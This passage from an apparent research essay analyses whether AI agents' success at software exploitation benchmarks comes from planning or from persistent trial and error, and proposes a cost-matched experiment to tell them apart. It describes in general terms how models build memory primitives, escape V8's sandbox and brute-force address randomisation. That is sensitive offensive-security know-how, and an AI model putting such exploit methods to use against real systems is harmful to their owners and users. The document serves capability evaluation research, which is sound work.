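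The middle rows show that an advantage for long attempts is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because a solver can get that advantage just by retaining what it has read or by keeping a primitive it found by luck. The last row shows that a benefit from fresh starts doesn't rule out good planning. A model might plan well half the time and still benefit from starting over because it doesn't abandon its bad plans.

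### One attempt against ten

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on five benchmarks, none of which involved hacking. They reanalysed finished attempts to estimate how often one attempt with the whole budget would succeed, and how often at least one of ten attempts would succeed if each had a tenth of the budget. The figures are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten overtake one |
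|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

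TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are the closest to exploitation, because the agent runs commands and sees the results. On both, one attempt does better than ten at small budgets, and ten do better near the cap. The ten attempts pull ahead once each has 500,000 to 1 million tokens on TerminalBench and 2.3 to 3 million on SWE-Bench Pro. If the chance of success per token were constant, one attempt and ten would do equally well at every budget, so an attempt evidently needs time to become productive and later becomes less so.

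However, the advantage of ten attempts at the cap may be partly an artefact, because many single attempts ended early for repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, when the models received feedback, 21.0% of attempts ended this way and 13.2% ran out of tokens. Ten attempts could therefore use compute that a single attempt left unused.

Counting input tokens also favours short attempts, because they have less history to resend with each call. Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the scaffold compacts it at 130,000. Ten attempts of 1 million tokens each would make about 310 calls in total, while one attempt of 10 million would make about 170.

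Newer models gained less from splitting. The rank correlation between release date and the gain from ten attempts was −0.73 on TerminalBench and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since a model that solves more tasks in one attempt has fewer left to gain. But a ceiling effect can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one on TerminalBench. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also did worse with ten attempts on FrontierMath, though that test had only 12 tasks. The trend is tentative because it is based on only six models, but it suggests that newer models stay productive for longer within an attempt.

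McFadyen and colleagues left out the cyber tasks because AISI had collected those results separately. AISI could still run a rough version of the test on its existing records, which include several long attempts at each task. If the chance of success stayed constant throughout an attempt, two attempts would both remain unsuccessful after 25 million tokens as often as one would after 50 million. This comparison is close to Zhao's test.

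*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over longer attempts at 14 optimisation problems, where the aim is to keep improving a score. The researchers gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session and compared their progress with that of independent sampling. Among n + m independent tries of equal quality, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with odds of n to m. Ten times as many tries therefore give odds of 10 to 1, or 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

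Several of the agents improved faster than this at first, but after the first few compactions they improved no faster, and often more slowly. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three sessions. The result was 264 Elo points better than one long session and 355 better than ten short ones, so it would win about 82% of comparisons with the long session and 89% with the short ones. If exploitation follows the same pattern, the best plan for a large budget is a few long attempts. The agents' slowdown after compaction also suggests that forgetting is one way they get stuck.

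### What the exploitation results favour

Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes in Wang and colleagues' six-hour ExploitGym test, which blind persistence doesn't explain. If its chance of solving each task had stayed constant over time, and the tasks' difficulty had varied evenly on a logarithmic scale, it would have solved about as many tasks between 30 minutes and six hours as between 2.5 and 30 minutes, since both are 12-fold increases. That would have roughly doubled its 15 exploits. In the two-hour runs, it worked for more than an hour on average, so giving up early explains only part of the plateau. More time also helped little because the model lacked the skill for the next step.

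Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench also rule out a constant chance of success per turn, at least for one stage, escaping V8's sandbox. With a constant chance and a 300-turn limit, the average escape would be expected no later than turn 150, because each escape leaves fewer runs that could still succeed. Mythos Preview's 41 escapes came at turn 206 on average, much too late for luck to be a likely explanation. Later turns were more likely to produce an escape, presumably because the model first had to build a primitive inside the sandbox. It may still have found each piece by trial and error, as the solver with two blind searches does.

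ExploitGym's times don't show whether better planning or more trial and error led to success. Wang and colleagues report that successful attempts averaged about 55 minutes for Mythos Preview and 50 for GPT-5.5, with a limit of two hours. Both averages are consistent with a constant chance of success per minute, which would give an average of at most 60 minutes. The agents also started from a known crash, so they had fewer stages to complete.

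Other evidence for planning is more direct but less conclusive. GPT-5.6 did much better on CyberBinGym with maximum reasoning than with none, but each maximum-effort attempt cost as much as 13 attempts without reasoning. Wijayadi and colleagues describe successful agents dropping weak leads and failed ones pursuing theories that the evidence had ruled out, but the researchers chose which cases to describe. Claude Opus 4 also changed its approach at the right times, but in web challenges rather than binary exploitation.

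The case for persistence rests partly on late solves and gains from retries. When Wijayadi and colleagues doubled GPT-5.6's attempts on CyberBinGym from one to two, its exploit rate rose by 8.3 points. Further attempts raised it by 8.5 points per doubling, almost exactly the straight line that the constant-chance model predicts. But independent attempts share no information, so a skilled planner's results could rise along the same line. The gains do show that luck affects whether an attempt succeeds.

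Fast feedback is a better argument for persistence, because a solver that can test an exploit in seconds can make many mistakes and still succeed. Yet the open models that Meta tested often guessed instead of using a debugger, and they solved very little even with ten attempts per challenge. Feedback helps most when the model uses it to change what it tries next.

### Trial and error that improves the plan

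Much of the work on an exploit combines planning with trial and error. In one ExploitGym task that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed only a debugging build of V8, while the normal build reported a harmless error. The model confirmed this, worked out which property of the input caused the fault, and changed the input until the normal build read memory it should not have. It then tried to read the flag directly and failed, so it developed stronger primitives and eventually ran its own code. It used each failed test to rule out an idea and plan the next attempt. The exploit was developed with the defences off and stopped working once they were turned back on.

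The patched program in CyberBinGym helps with both planning and testing. Comparing it with the old version can show where the flaw is, and running both shows whether an input crashes only the old one. Wijayadi and colleagues audited 26 successful attempts and found that in 17, a difference between the versions or a test using the patched one led directly to the flaw the agent exploited. On 20 matched tasks, providing the patched program also reduced the average cost from $36.59 to $31.42. A solver that tried inputs at random and ignored the results would have gained much less from the patched program.

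Good planning also includes knowing when repetition will work. With standard defences on, GPT-5.6 exploited one program by connecting repeatedly until the memory addresses it could not fully predict happened to suit its exploit. On another program, it found that the canary changed with every connection, so it could not build on earlier guesses. The model had to understand each program to decide whether to use brute force.

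Research on other kinds of agents suggests that acting more can be better than thinking longer. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compared ways to spend a fixed token budget and found that taking more steps with less reasoning per step gave the highest success rate. This is consistent with the CyberBinGym result, which compared maximum reasoning with none and let the costs differ. Beyond some level of reasoning, running another experiment may help more than reasoning further.

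Deciding which experiment to run matters too. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly chooses what work to do next. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, this agent beat ordinary control in every matched comparison at the main budgets. It also kept improving where ordinary control often levelled off. Persistence probably helps a model more when it makes these choices well.

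The best evidence for combining planning with trial and error in binary exploitation comes from Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama's study. Agents did far better on hard challenges once they had records of their own failed attempts. Trial and error produced the information, but the agents benefited only once they could use it to plan the next attempt.

### Rival explanations

Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with published solutions rather than from planning or persistence. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* notes that standard pwn challenges are the most common and therefore the most thoroughly written up. It similarly attributes models' surprising strength on browsers to the large amount of public security research on them. The paper's own agent solved 20 challenges from a beginners' contest in under ten minutes, faster than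 a long search would usually allow.

If familiarity were the whole explanation, models would solve well-documented tasks quickly and gain little from large budgets. That fits many contest results better than it fits the late successes on real software. Wijayadi and colleagues saw no apparent memorisation of specific flaws in the records they inspected, and the V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff. New tasks rule out remembering a solution but not knowing a general technique. A model may still need to recognise a familiar technique to plan at all.

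Reinforcement learning on security tasks is another possible cause. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. A captured flag is a convenient reward because software can check it. This training could teach a model to plan, use a debugger or just keep going, so it might explain either better planning or more trial and error. *Thinking vs. Doing* argues that agents need training, not just prompting, to make good use of longer interaction. The coaching experiment on ExploitBench fits that view, since reminders to continue barely improved Opus 4.7's results. This explanation is hard to test because outside evaluators usually can't see what security training a model has had.

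Scaffolds have improved over the same period. Macaulay and colleagues argue that pwn was once hard for language models because compiled programs don't read like language, exploitation requires an interactive debugger, and many challenges use strange formats. Scaffolds reduced all three obstacles by letting models run tools, read errors and try again. Based on published benchmarks, they conclude that adding a scaffold improves results more than moving to the next model generation. That may be true of the change from chat windows to agents, but it can't explain recent differences between models in the same scaffold, such as the wide gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in ExploitBench's plain scaffold.

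Stronger base models may also read code faster and know more about how programs manage memory. If a newer model is four times as fast on every task, its r in the constant-chance model is four times as high, so its curve moves to the left on a logarithmic axis but gets no steeper in the middle. McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on AISI's hacking tasks, so a uniform increase in speed is probably not enough to explain their results. The curve would steepen if newer models had some chance on tasks that were impossible for older ones, or if they improved most on hard tasks. Either better knowledge or better planning could cause both changes. The oldest models' results may also have looked flat because those models were still at the bottom of their curves.

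### A cost-matched experiment

To measure what extra compute does, researchers could hold the model, scaffold and tasks fixed and compare different ways of spending the same amount on each task. Fixing the model and scaffold would rule out differences in training and tools. GPT-5.6 would be suitable because its reasoning can be turned off. At CyberBinGym's prices, $120 would buy about four ordinary attempts at maximum effort or 50 without reasoning.

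| Reasoning | How to spend $120 on each task |
|---|---|
| Maximum | One long attempt |
| Maximum | Four independent attempts of $30 |
| Maximum | Four attempts of $30 in sequence, each with notes from earlier failures |
| None | One long attempt |
| None | About 50 independent attempts |

If the model searches blindly, the first three conditions should give the same success rate, and so should the last two. If it builds up understanding as it works, one long attempt should beat four independent ones, and notes should recover much of the difference. If it gets stuck, independent attempts should beat the long one. Comparing the two reasoning settings would answer the cost objection to the CyberBinGym test. Persistence could replace reasoning at that price if 50 cheap attempts solved as many tasks as the best maximum-effort condition, but not if they solved far fewer.

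A sixth condition would repeat the long maximum-effort attempt without a debugger or error messages, so the agent would learn only whether each exploit had worked. Its performance would drop to the extent that it had relied on crashes to improve its plan, and would stay the same if it had ignored feedback.

The experiment would need more tasks than the 20 in CyberBinGym's tests. About 85 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points in solve rate between two conditions, assuming they disagree on a quarter of the tasks. Six conditions would cost at most about $61,000, and less in practice because attempts stop when they succeed. The tasks should be newer than the model's training data and have known solutions, so that memorised answers and flaws that can't be exploited don't distort the result. Adding a few intermediate reasoning settings would make the experiment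 more useful, at extra cost.

The scaffold should keep each attempt going until it succeeds or has used up its share of the budget. Otherwise, unused budget will cause the same problem as in the comparison between one attempt and ten. Researchers should also spread the runs over several days, because Zhao warns that runs launched together can share faults, which makes their outcomes more alike and biases the estimates. They should choose the tasks in advance and give each one the same number of attempts, because repeating harder tasks more often can make a constant chance of success look like a changing one.

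Success rates alone would still not distinguish a good plan from a lucky find that the model kept. Researchers would also have to record when the agent triggered the flaw, gained its first exploit primitive and captured the flag in each attempt. Reviewers who don't know which attempts succeeded could then read a random sample and count how often the agent changed its approach after finding evidence against it, and how often it repeated an experiment that had already failed.
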